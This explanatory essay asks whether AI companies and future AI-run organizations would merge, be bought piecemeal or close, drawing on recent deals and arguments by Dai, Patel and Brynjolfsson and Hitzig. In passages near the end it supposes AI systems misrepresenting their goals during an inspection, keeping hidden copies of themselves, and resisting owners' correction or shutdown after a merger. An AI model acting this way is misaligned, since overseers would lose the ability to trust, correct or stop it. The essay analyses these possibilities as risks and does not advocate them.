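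Political influence is mostly outside the scope of merger review. EU member states can intervene in a merger to protect interests such as public security or media diversity, but the European Commission does not ask whether the combined company would have too much influence over lawmakers. A fair test for this would be hard to write, because officials would have to judge which companies had too much influence, and a government could use the test against companies that opposed it.

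The European Commission also approved more than 99% of the mergers it reviewed over the past ten years, and cleared 95% without conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* (2026). The approval rate understates the law's effect, because companies avoid proposing mergers they expect the Commission to block. It is also high because most mergers pose little threat to competition.

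But regulators judge each merger separately, usually by how it would change competition in a particular market. A company that buys a firm in each of ten unrelated industries may pass all ten reviews and still end up with more employees, more data and more money for lobbying.

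## How have AI companies ended so far?

People run today's AI companies, so how they end shows what is valuable in them and who buys it, but not how AI managers would behave. The best-known AI companies have seldom simply closed. More often, a larger technology company has bought the whole firm or made a hire-and-license deal, paying for the firm's key staff and a license to its technology but leaving the legal company in place.

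### What moved and what stayed

An AI company's main assets are its staff, data, computer chips, customers and model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Well-known deals and closures have divided these assets in different ways. Most of the deal prices in this section come from press reports.

| Company | Deal or closure | What moved | What stayed | Control afterwards |
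|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argo AI | Closed, October 2022 | Some staff and technology, to Ford and Volkswagen | No continuing business | Ford and Volkswagen, its main owners |
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024, about $650 million | Two founders, most staff, a license to its models | Its own model weights and its chatbot | Its shareholders, under a new chief executive |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024, about $330 million | Chief executive, most staff, a license to its models and some data | A small team | Its shareholders, under new managers |
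| Character.AI | Google, August 2024, about $2.7 billion | Two founders, about 30 researchers, a license to its models | Its chatbot service, users and most staff | Its shareholders, under a new chief executive |
| Builder.ai | Insolvent, May 2025 | $37 million in cash, to a lender | Large debts | Insolvency officials |
| Scale AI | Meta, June 2025, $14.3 billion for 49% | Founder and some staff | Most staff and the data business | Its other shareholders, since Meta's stake has no votes |
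| Windsurf | Google, July 2025, about $2.4 billion | Chief executive, about 40 staff, a license to its technology | Product, customers and about 250 staff | Cognition, which bought what was left |
| Groq | Nvidia, December 2025, about $20 billion | Chief executive, leading engineers, a license to its chip technology | Its cloud service | Its shareholders, under new managers |
| xAI | SpaceX, February 2026, $250 billion in shares | The whole company | Nothing outside SpaceX | Elon Musk, through SpaceX |
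| Poolside | Nvidia, August 2026, $6 billion | A license to its model-building software, job offers to 109 staff | Three founders and the rest of the company | Its founders and investors |

SpaceX's purchase of xAI is by far the largest acquisition of an AI company. Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) reports that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and that xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each of their own. At those values, they got a fifth of the combined company. Outlook Business' *SpaceX Acquires xAI* called it the largest merger or acquisition ever, ahead of a $203 billion deal by Vodafone in 2000. SpaceX gained the Grok chatbot and the social network X. xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026).

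Musk was chief executive of both companies, so the price is weak evidence of what an outside buyer would have paid. A merger between two of Musk's companies can also fail. On 7 December 2026, SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla announced that they had ended merger talks because they could not agree on valuation and other terms, according to ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026). Special committees of each board had negotiated the terms. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Musk had about 84% of the votes at SpaceX but only about 20% at Tesla, so Tesla's other shareholders had considerable say.

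A buyer can get a company's data before it owns the company. Musk wrote in May 2026 that a new Grok model had trained on a lot of data from Cursor, an AI coding tool. SpaceXAI was still buying Cursor in July, according to PCWPlus.hu's *Névleg is összeolvadt a SpaceX és az xAi*.

### How a company can stay alive with little in it

A hire-and-license deal splits a company instead of transferring it whole. The company licenses its technology to the buyer for a large fee and passes most of the money to its shareholders. The buyer offers jobs to the people it wants, and those who accept resign and sign new contracts. The old company keeps its name, patents, customers, debts and lawsuits, along with the staff who received no offer or turned one down.

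The shareholders can therefore receive a takeover price without giving up their shares. Poolside, which develops models for computer programming, plans to pay the $6 billion from Nvidia to its investors by the end of 2027, according to *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia is also investing $1 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money, which gives it about 8% of Poolside and leaves the existing owners with about 92%.

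How much of the company remains after such a deal varies widely. Poolside told its investors that its deal was neither an acquisition nor an "acquihire", a purchase made to get a company's staff. Its founders are staying, and the license is non-exclusive, so Poolside can keep using the software and license it to others.

Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, lost its chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and the large majority of its staff to Nvidia, according to 杨, in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. Groq had been worth about $7 billion before the deal. By August 2026 it had new managers and had raised money from investors including Nvidia at a valuation of $3.5 billion. That was much less than Nvidia had paid for a license and a team.

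OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, another maker of AI coding tools, for about $3 billion, but the agreement lapsed in July 2025. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and about 40 others the same day, and the remaining business needed a buyer almost at once. Three days later, the coding company Cognition agreed to buy it, including the product, brand and customers. Within a month, Cognition had dismissed 30 of the remaining staff and offered the others money to leave.

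A deal can also drive customers away, as happened to Scale AI, which prepared training data for several competing AI developers. After Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, Google and OpenAI cut back their work with the company, presumably to keep a firm close to Meta from seeing their training data. Scale laid off 14% of its staff a month later.

These deals are fast, and the buyer doesn't take on old debts and lawsuits. They may also help the buyer keep the people it wants, because staff who accept a job offer have chosen their new employer, unlike the acquired workers in Kim's study. But many who accept may have seen little future in staying at their old company.

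None of these companies would count as an exit in the studies of listed companies, even if most of their staff had left, because each still exists as a legal entity and nobody has bought control of it. As hire-and-license deals become more common, counts of acquisitions will increasingly understate how often large companies absorb small ones.

### How competition authorities treat these deals

American law requires companies to report large purchases of shares or assets in advance. Hiring people is not such a purchase, and a non-exclusive license generally isn't either, because the seller can still use the technology and license it to others. Hire-and-license deals can therefore avoid the automatic review that a takeover of the same company would face. The authorities can still challenge a deal that nobody had to report, but they have to find out about it and decide to investigate.

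In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal to hire Inflection's team and license its technology counted as a merger, because a team and its know-how can amount to a business. It cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor. Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger, but could not review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany. The European Commission dropped its review after the EU's highest court ruled, in another case, that countries could not refer mergers to the Commission if they had no power to review those mergers themselves.

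The British decision matters most for later deals because it found that a deal can count as a merger even if no company is bought. But none of these reviews changed what Microsoft could do with Inflection's staff or technology.

The US Department of Justice is investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust review, according to a New York Times report relayed in Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) puts the deal at $17 billion instead of the usually reported $20 billion. Buying Groq at either price would normally have required Nvidia to report the purchase to antitrust regulators.

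According to 许 in *规避反垄断审查？*, the investigation began soon after the deal. It could end in a fine or a finding that Nvidia did nothing wrong, but the people who described it did not expect the department to demand that the deal be reversed. Nvidia's spokesperson presented the deal as a success for American innovation. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission said in January 2026 that his agency had also begun examining such deals, and two senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, called them mergers in all but name.

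A fine alone would be a weak deterrent. The penalty for failing to report a deal is a little over $50,000 a day, so a full year of fines would total nearly $20 million, or about 0.1% of what Nvidia reportedly paid. An order to undo the deal would be a harsher penalty, but a court can hardly make engineers return to a former employer.

### Full purchases

Large companies still buy technology firms outright. *The 10 Biggest Tech M&A Deals In 2026 (So Far)* (Whiting, 2026) lists Google's completed $32 billion purchase of Wiz and Palo Alto Networks' $25 billion purchase of CyberArk. Both acquired firms sell computer security. AI was one of the buyers' reasons for the deals, but it was not the acquired firms' main product.

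Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion is closer to the center of the AI industry. Hugging Face runs the best-known site where developers share AI models that anyone can download. Its value lies mainly in the site's many users, whom Nvidia could not gain through a license and a hundred job offers. That may be why Nvidia wanted all of Hugging Face but not all of Groq or Poolside.

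In a much smaller deal, Apple acquired the staff and patents of Ascend.io in June 2026. The deal became public only through a European Commission list of acquisitions, and PYMNTS's *Apple Acquires AI Firm Ascend.io Talent and Patents* (2026) reported it at the end of October. EU law requires the largest digital platforms to tell the Commission about purchases too small for ordinary merger review. Without that rule, the deal might have stayed unknown, as many small ones probably do.

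### Outright failures

Builder.ai, a London company, used AI and human programmers to make apps. It had raised more than $450 million from investors, including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and had been valued at over $1 billion. Its managers forecast $220 million of revenue for 2024, but later cut the estimate to about $55 million. In May 2025 a lender took $37 million from its bank accounts, and the company could not keep operating. A potential buyer would have had good reason to doubt its reported finances, and much of its work depended on programmers anyone could hire.

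Argo AI, an American developer of self-driving cars, had better technology but still closed. Investors valued it at about $7 billion in 2020, and it had around 2,000 employees. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it in October 2022 because they expected fully self-driving cars to take many more years to make money. In the earlier model's terms, a buyer would have faced a very high integration cost, because Argo needed billions of dollars more before it could sell anything. Part of the organization survived, as both carmakers hired some of Argo's staff and Ford put about 550 people into a new subsidiary that works on driver assistance.

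Olive AI, which automated office work for American hospitals, was worth $4 billion in 2021 and closed in October 2023. It sold its remaining businesses to two other healthcare companies.

These are prominent cases, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all AI companies close. Small startups often shut down without the press coverage that a deal worth billions gets. The failures suggest that a closed AI company can still pass on working teams and products, much as Lehman Brothers did.

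### The forecast that only two or three would be left

The forum post *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?* predicted that mergers might leave only two or three major players out of about a dozen within two years. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) It argued that computing power decides who leads, and that competitors can copy any company's methods within 6 to 12 months. The possible mergers it listed included xAI with Meta, Anthropic with Google, and OpenAI with Microsoft and Apple.

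The post is undated, but it was probably written in the second half of 2024. It mentions SSI, which was founded in June 2024, and one reply treats 2027 to 2029 as three to five years away. If so, the two years had run out by the end of 2026, though the title allows a third.

The forecast did not come true within two years. At least ten companies were still developing large general-purpose models in late 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu in China. None of the suggested combinations had happened. Even if only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google count as major players, mergers do not explain why there are three, because all three were already leading developers in 2024.

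The post's own argument about copying may explain part of the error. If a company can copy a competitor's methods within a year, it has little reason to pay billions for them, because building its own version costs less. Mistral and the Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their models, so a small company can adapt one without merging with anyone, and a large company can study it for free.

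One reply to the post anticipated another reason, which was that companies might not need to pool their money. It suggested that a single system for training models might cost $200 billion or more by 2027 to 2029, and that companies would either stop growing for a while or become able to pay for such systems themselves. By late 2026, the leading developers were raising money from the public. SpaceX listed its shares in June and Anthropic in November, and OpenAI planned to follow in 2027.

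The forecast was more accurate about Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips. The author wrote that Nvidia might realize it could build AI itself. Nvidia has since licensed Poolside's software for making models and agreed to buy Hugging Face. The remaining developers are also not entirely independent of each other. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic and owns part of it.

### Why the leading laboratories are hard to take over

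A bidder can't gain control of Anthropic by buying its shares on the stock market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of stock, of which the public can buy only one, Class A. Two single shares hold most of the power:

- **The trust's share.** The Long-Term Benefit Trust uses it to elect a majority of the board. It has no expiry date.
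- **The founders' share.** A company owned by the seven co-founders holds it. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors, and issuing new stock can't dilute it.

Neither share entitles its holder to any of Anthropic's profits. Amazon and Google mainly hold a class of stock that does entitle them to part of the profits but normally has no votes.

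A bidder that bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the ordinary vote and could not elect any director against the wishes of the trust and the founders. A friendly buyer seeking a merger would need the approval of the board, most of whose members the trust elects, and then of the founders, who hold a majority of the shareholder vote.

A high price may not be enough to buy Anthropic. The trust's arrangements keep its trustees from having a financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, so they would gain nothing from a generous offer. The founders would gain a lot, since each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg also reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which means each founder owns about 1.4% and the seven together own about 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which would leave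 them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote.

The founders lose control of their share of the vote if most of them can't agree on how to use it. Their votes are then split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, which would give a large outside shareholder more influence. They lose the share entirely if their holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days. In both cases, the trust would still elect most of the board. The trust was less secure before the listing, when a large enough majority of investors could end the arrangement, as Fortune (2026) reported in June.

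Other leading developers are also hard to take over. Musk holds enough votes to block a bid for SpaceXAI, as do the founders of Google and Meta at their companies. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the board of the business. In February 2025, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion to buy control of OpenAI from the nonprofit, and the board refused.

Unequal voting rights have also become common among companies that go public. In 2025, 41% of American companies that went public had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, technology companies of this kind have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Investors are more willing to accept such terms from companies that already look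 promising, so the higher returns do not show that entrenched founders run companies better.

AI labs are much easier to buy when they are small. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about £400 million, and DeepMind is now the center of Google's AI research.

No share structure can keep employees from leaving, either. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to go. The board had full legal control of the company, but within five days it had brought Altman back and most of its members had agreed to resign.

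## Would AI-run organizations merge instead of dying?

AI-run organizations could probably merge more easily than human firms do, but they might have less reason to. If AI makes a business easy to absorb, it may also make that business easy to copy, and a company that can copy a rival has little need to buy it. Mergers would still make sense where the rival owned something hard to copy, such as scarce computer chips, private data or a license. This is a forecast, because AI systems run only tiny organizations today.

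### What AI systems run today

Andon Labs began with an AI-run vending machine and now has shops and cafés where AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) make the decisions. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive and other agents that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. People do the physical work. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers.

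Andon Labs describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers, but people still step in. In August 2026, Luna, the AI manager of its San Francisco shop, recommended firing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

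The shop was losing money in September, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. A Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona was also unprofitable in November. It had fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026). On many of those days, the fees for running the AI matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

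Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, has bought three small online businesses for its agents to run, with a human owner who sets the direction and approves the most important decisions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*). Since the purchase, monthly revenue has risen 127.7% at one business and fallen 3% at another, and the third is too new to judge. Three businesses are too few to show whether AI managers are good at taking over companies.

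Skyfall's agents also had trouble coordinating. During a routine website update, two agents kept passing the work back and forth. Neither took responsibility for it, and one lacked the access to make the change. The network of agents eventually changed its own rules and, in effect, added a layer of management: a coordinating agent now settles such disagreements.

### Why firms stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase explained why firms exist and why they do not grow forever. Using a market costs something, because buyers and sellers have to find out prices and negotiate contracts. Inside a firm, a manager can tell people what to do instead. But organizing work inside a firm also has a cost, which rises as the firm grows. The firm therefore expands until organizing one more task inside costs as much as buying it outside.

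Coase suggested three reasons why a single firm does not produce everything. Each additional task may cost more to organize than the last. Managers of a larger firm may make more mistakes about where to use their people and equipment. And a large firm may have to pay more for some of what it needs, for example because capable managers would rather run their own small businesses.

AI could weaken all three limits. An AI manager might keep track of far more tasks than a person can, and it would not need extra pay to give up its independence. Coase thought the telephone and telegraph had tended to make firms larger by making distant operations cheaper to manage.

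But the same invention can also make markets cheaper to use. Suppose company A buys parts from company B. B spends 100 a year organizing its work, and the two companies spend another 8 on their contracts. A gains from taking over B only if it can organize B's work for less than 108. If A's human managers would need 115, the companies stay separate. If AI managers could do it for 103, a merger would save 5. But if AI also cut the cost of the contracts to 2, staying separate would cost 102, and the companies would have no reason to merge. Coase noted in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of organizing work within a firm and the cost of using markets, so their effect on the size of firms depends on which cost changes more.

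### Copies that share the same goals

Wei Dai, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, expects the cost of organizing work inside firms to fall dramatically. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) observes that coordination costs grow faster than the number of people involved, and attributes much of this to conflicting interests. Employees may avoid work, hide bad news or compete for promotion, so a company pays other people to supervise and audit them.

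Economists call this a principal-agent problem, meaning that the person who does the work and the person it is done for want different things. Dai argued that if every worker were an AI system that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, nearly all the costs of conflicting interests would disappear. Companies could then grow much larger. Judging by efficiency alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI system should not run the entire economy.

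One of Dai's examples is a merger between monopolies in different industries. Suppose one company makes a component for 20, and another sells the finished product and has no other costs. If the price is *p*, customers buy 100 − *p* units. Each company sets the price that is best for itself:

| | Price of the component | Price to customers | Units sold | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | 60 | 80 | 20 | 1,200 |
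| One company that passes on the component at cost | 20 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |

The merged company earns more, and customers pay less. Human firms can merge for this reason too, but managers of the two divisions may still exaggerate their costs if their pay depends on their own division's profit. Copies of an AI system with the same goals could tell each other their true costs.

A commenter on Dai's post quoted a similar argument from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which adds that an AI system would have no unhappy employees for competitors to hire away. Acquiring an AI-run organization would therefore avoid one of the main problems in human takeovers, which is that the target's staff leave.

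AI systems with different goals might also merge, an idea that *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* takes from an earlier post by Dai. In theory, a system's goals can take the form of a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number according to how much the system prefers it. If two systems have the functions U₁ and U₂, a merged system could pursue

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

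where the weight *w*, between 0 and 1, depends on what they agree. Suppose each system controls 50 units of resources and spends 10 of them guarding against the other. Together they can use 80 units for their goals. If they merged and no longer needed protection, they could use all 100.

The weights can be hard to agree on. Suppose one unit of resources adds 3 points to U₁ or 1 point to U₂. With equal weights, the merged system does best by spending everything on the first goal, so the second system would gain nothing by merging. If the second goal has more than three-quarters of the total weight, the merged system spends everything on that goal instead. The two systems would need to agree on something other than weights, such as a fixed share of the resources for each goal. The problem is smaller if each goal becomes harder to advance as more resources go into it.

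Today's AI systems do not have an explicit utility function that anyone could extract and average with another. Whatever goals they have are spread across the numbers in a neural network. Dai's argument about copies is the stronger of the two because it does not depend on such functions. It requires only that all the copies reliably follow the same person's intentions.

### Copying a successful company

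In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks why the best-run companies have not copied themselves into every industry. Branwen explains that evolution needs variation, selection and replication. Companies vary, and the weak ones eventually fail, but a company cannot copy itself faithfully because it consists of people. A new division may lack whatever made the parent successful.

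An AI-run firm would not have this limit, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he imagines a company copying its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, as many times as its computers allow. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers. A central system could also take in what every copy had learned, so the firm would no longer lose knowledge when an employee left.

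Patel combines this with Coase's theory and concludes that firms would probably become much larger, but gives only a 25% chance that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

The essay gives more support to internal growth than to mergers. Patel asks why a company would keep paying another firm's profit margin if it could do the same work itself. The same question applies to paying a takeover price.

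### A model of central control

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner cannot run an economy well, because people on the spot hold much of the necessary knowledge. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig present a formal model of how AI could centralize business. They argue that AI weakens Hayek's objection by turning local knowledge into data and by letting a headquarters process more of it.

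The basic model has a headquarters and two local managers, each running, for example, a café. Contracts cannot cover everything that might happen, so ownership affects how much effort each side puts in. A manager who owns the café can keep running it if negotiations with headquarters fail, so has more reason to learn what the neighborhood likes.

Two numbers affect which arrangement is better. The first, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. The other, α, is the share of the value of that effort that the manager could realize without headquarters. Leaving out what is the same under both arrangements, the manager's incentive is proportional to λ/6 under central ownership and to 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. Multiplying both by 6 gives the condition

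λ > 1 + 3α.

If it holds, central ownership produces more in total. When α is 0.2, coordination has to make a manager's effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Central ownership can be better even below that level, because headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés.

This result assumes that knowledge can be transferred. If only the manager can know what the neighborhood likes, headquarters gains nothing from owning a café without its manager, and local ownership is always better in the model.

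Headquarters also needs enough capacity to use what it knows. If there are *N* cafés and it can follow only *K* of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can follow 50 of them needs λ above about 2.4. If AI lets it follow all 100, it needs λ above only about 1.2. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

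Their early evidence comes mostly from retail. In the 1980s, the headquarters of the bakery chain Mrs. Fields used software to tell each shop when to bake, which cookies to promote and when to call in more staff. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. The share of sales made by the four largest American retailers rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%.

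Acquisitions are part of this pattern. Private investment funds often buy a company and then add smaller ones to it, in businesses as different as opticians and car washes. These additions rose from 43% of all buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020.

This evidence fits the predictions, but people managed all these companies, and most of the changes came before modern AI. Investment funds may also have bought more small firms for other reasons, such as cheap borrowing. The model also compares who should own a business without explaining how they come to own it, such as whether a headquarters would buy a hundred existing cafés or open a hundred new ones.

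Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe conditions in which control would stay local. AI may handle rare situations poorly because it has little data on them, and some knowledge may never become data. Decisions that have to be made within milliseconds may need to be made nearby. The law may require a human to decide, and people may want that even when the law doesn't require it, as in criminal sentencing. Some of headquarters' own knowledge could also become easier to pass on, which would help local owners manage without headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy if AI keeps improving.

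### Objections to one giant organization

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found Dai's argument quite compelling but raised several objections in the comments on Dai's post. In Shah's experience, the trouble in large companies was that the overall plan was too big and complicated for any employee to understand. Workers who shared all the company's goals would still have to exchange a lot of information. Skyfall's agents, for example, got stuck over responsibility and access, and nothing suggests they had different goals.

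Dai replied that a company could run each division almost like a separate firm, with the chief executive stepping in only for the rare decisions where coordination helps. Dai credits this idea to the economist Robin Hanson. Such a company would gain something from each merger without having to plan everything centrally. Shah answered that its divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so the company might not notice when one of them was doing badly. Dai thought separate accounts for each division would reveal this. Shah agreed that they could, unless the division had become a monopoly, with no other firm to compare it with.

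By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicting interests are the largest cost of running a big company. Dai was still somewhat unsure, partly because Hanson had written that even workers with identical values can coordinate badly.

#### Losing the test of the market

Branwen and Patel both think that a company needs a test it cannot rig. A company's internal plans can be fast and detailed but wrong, and if they are wrong, customers eventually stop paying. Bankruptcy is a very crude signal, because it doesn't show which of the company's millions of decisions were to blame, but the company cannot dispute it.

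Branwen compares this to how the AI company DeepMind trained agents to play a team video game. Each agent learned quickly from the points it scored during a match, but an agent can score points and still lose. DeepMind therefore trained 30 agents at once and used match results to replace weaker agents with altered copies of better ones. This second process is slower and works only if there are several agents to compare.

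If mergers left a single organization, it could still measure its profits, but they would be poor evidence of whether it was well run, because customers would have nowhere else to go. Patel gives this as a reason one firm might not take over the whole economy, but adds that this may change as AI systems improve.

Identical copies can also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 100 independent companies each have a 5% chance per year of making a ruinous decision. About five of them fail in an average year, and the others carry on. If 100 copies of one AI system run all the companies and face the same decision, there is a 5% chance each year that every company fails together. Over twenty years, the chance of this happening at least once is 64%. An attacker who found a way to manipulate one copy could also use it on the rest.

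An organization could protect itself by having different AI systems check one another, but it would lose some of the shared goals and easy communication that were supposed to make it efficient. AI-run organizations that became very large by copying might therefore fail less often than human firms but do more damage when they did fail.

#### Merger law

Shah expected laws against excessive corporate power to keep working. Dai replied that the American ban on mergers that harm competition may not cover a merger between two existing monopolies in different industries. Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would be enough to stop such a merger, but wanted a lawyer's opinion. Dai's reading fits the usual practice of judging mergers one market at a time.

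Dai also thought countries might weaken these laws. If giant AI-run companies were more efficient, a country that prevented them would fall behind others economically and militarily. Shah objected that inefficient countries don't disappear the way failed companies do, so competition might not force countries to change their laws, except through war. Dai accepted that public fear of concentrated power would help preserve the laws in some countries. Neither had evidence to settle this question, which depends more on politics than on AI.

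#### Checking another system's goals

The buyer of a human firm can inspect its accounts and contracts, but AI systems merging their goals would each need to know the other's actual goals. Nobody can yet read a system's goals reliably from its neural network, and a system that expected an inspection could have reason to misrepresent them. It could also keep a hidden copy of itself with its old goals.

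Two systems might jointly build a third with agreed goals and then hand over their resources to it. They would still have to check each other's contributions and make sure that neither had kept anything back. Exact copies have an easier task because they can compare their files, but they may still pursue different aims if their instructions differ.

An ordinary acquisition avoids most of this problem. The buyer can switch off the target's AI system and use its own, so it doesn't need to trust the target's goals. Integration would be very cheap, but the buyer would be taking over the target's assets without merging the two AI systems.

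### Why buy what you can copy?

None of these writers weighs cheaper integration against cheaper copying in a single calculation. The following comparison is an inference from the earlier model of a company sale, and its numbers are invented. In the terms of the table below, a buyer will pay at most the lower of V − C and B, and the owners will accept at least the higher of S and L.

| | Human firm | AI-run firm |
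|---|---|---|
| V, value in the buyer's hands | 95 | 95 |
| C, integration cost | 10 | 1 |
| B, cost of building the same business | 120 | 30 |
| Most the buyer will pay | 85 | 30 |
| S, value as it stands | 70 | 20 |
| L, liquidation value | 45 | 45 |
| Least the owners will accept | 70 | 45 |
| Result | Sale at 70 to 85 | No sale of the whole firm |

The AI-run firm is easier to absorb, but nobody will pay more than 30 for it, because building another one would cost 30. The owners can get 45 by closing it and selling its chips, so they liquidate it. In this example, AI makes liquidation more likely.

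The chips can be worth more than the cost of building the whole business if the buyer has a better AI system that does the same work with fewer chips. Competitors with better systems can also charge the target's customers less, which is why the target's value as it stands has fallen to 20.

If only the integration cost had changed, the buyer would have paid up to 94, making a sale easier. If the cost of building had also fallen to 30, but the firm were still worth 70 on its own, the owners would have kept it. So cheap copying prevents the sale, but the firm closes only once its business is worth less than its parts.

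A buyer has a reason to pay more when the target has something that is hard to reproduce:

- **Chips that are already running.** Suppose new chips and power connections take years to get, which raises the cost of building the business to 80. The target's chips would also sell for more, say 60. A working data center could then change hands as a whole for anything between 60 and 80.
- **Data.** If nobody else can collect the same records, building an equivalent business might cost 75. The owners would accept 45, so a sale is possible. Patel expects data and intellectual property to become a firm's main protection once labor is easy to copy. General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers, for instance, but that does not give it Tesla's driving data.
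- **Licenses.** A bank's license usually belongs to the legal company. Someone who wants to start at once may have to buy the company, even if the software behind it costs almost nothing to copy.

A buyer may also want to remove a competitor. Suppose the target is worth 50 as it stands, so its owners would keep it open, and the buyer would earn 25 more if it disappeared. The buyer would pay up to 55 (30 for the business and 25 for the end of competition), so a sale is possible at 50 to 55. This motive disappears if the target is about to close anyway. It also disappears if a newcomer could replace the target for another 30, so buying a rival to end competition is profitable only where something keeps new rivals out.

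Even a valuable asset does not always lead to a merger. The owner of data or software can sell copies to several customers and remain legally independent. AI companies already make deals of this kind when they license their technology.

Whether AI-run organizations would merge or close therefore depends on what stays scarce. If AI systems can reproduce almost everything a competitor does, weak organizations would close and stronger ones would buy their hardware. If chips, data or licenses remain hard to get, AI-run organizations would have more reason to buy each other than human firms do, because they would be so easy to integrate.

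### Three ways to end up with fewer organizations

AI-run organizations might merge by agreement, buy the assets of failed competitors, or grow until their competitors had nothing left worth selling. All three could reduce the number of organizations equally but leave people with very different amounts of influence over the result.

A merger by agreement gives people the most opportunities to intervene. As long as human law applies, boards and shareholders have to approve the deal, and regulators can stop it or set conditions. But shareholders may not understand what they are approving. Patel expects the gap between managers and shareholders to widen, because AI managers would know almost everything about the firm while shareholders would know no more than they do now.

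The terms of the merger would matter as much as the approval. Suppose one organization's AI system lets its owners correct it or shut it down, and the other's does not. A merged system cannot fully both allow and resist such control, so the owners who had it might lose it. If both systems reliably follow human instructions, the merger instead increases the power of whoever gives those instructions. Shah worried most about this happening in a government that voters could no longer control.

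When an organization fails and others buy its assets, its AI system may stop running and no longer pursue whatever goals it had. Creditors and courts help decide who gets the chips and data, and a government could try to stop a dominant company from buying them. People would have less time to decide than in a planned merger, especially if the failed organization provided something essential. The buyer would gain computing power without taking on the failed organization's commitments to its staff or customers, unless a court required it.

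Growth without purchases leaves the fewest opportunities to intervene, because there is no deal for shareholders to vote on or for merger authorities to review. Governments could still use laws against abusing a monopoly, but such cases usually take years and begin after the company has become dominant. In Dai's most extreme scenario, a government puts the whole economy under one AI system, leaving no independent authority to object.

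Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that the political effects of centralization depend mainly on whether those in control have to answer to anyone. They warn of three effects, none of which requires a merger. Large firms can lobby more effectively, and AI companies increasingly control what information people see. People may also invest less in education if AI takes over the decisions that used to reward it, which could make them less able to take part in politics.

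Researchers could tell the three outcomes apart by looking at prices, what happens to the smaller organization's AI system, and where the larger organization's growth comes from.

| | Merger by agreement | Purchase of a failed firm's assets | Growth without purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Well above what the assets would bring in separately | Close to what the assets would bring in separately | None, or very little |
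| The smaller organization's AI system | Its goals or knowledge continue in the combined one | Usually stops running | Loses its customers and stops running |
| The larger organization's growth | A jump on the date of the deal | Hardware and data from organizations that closed | New capacity that it built or rented |

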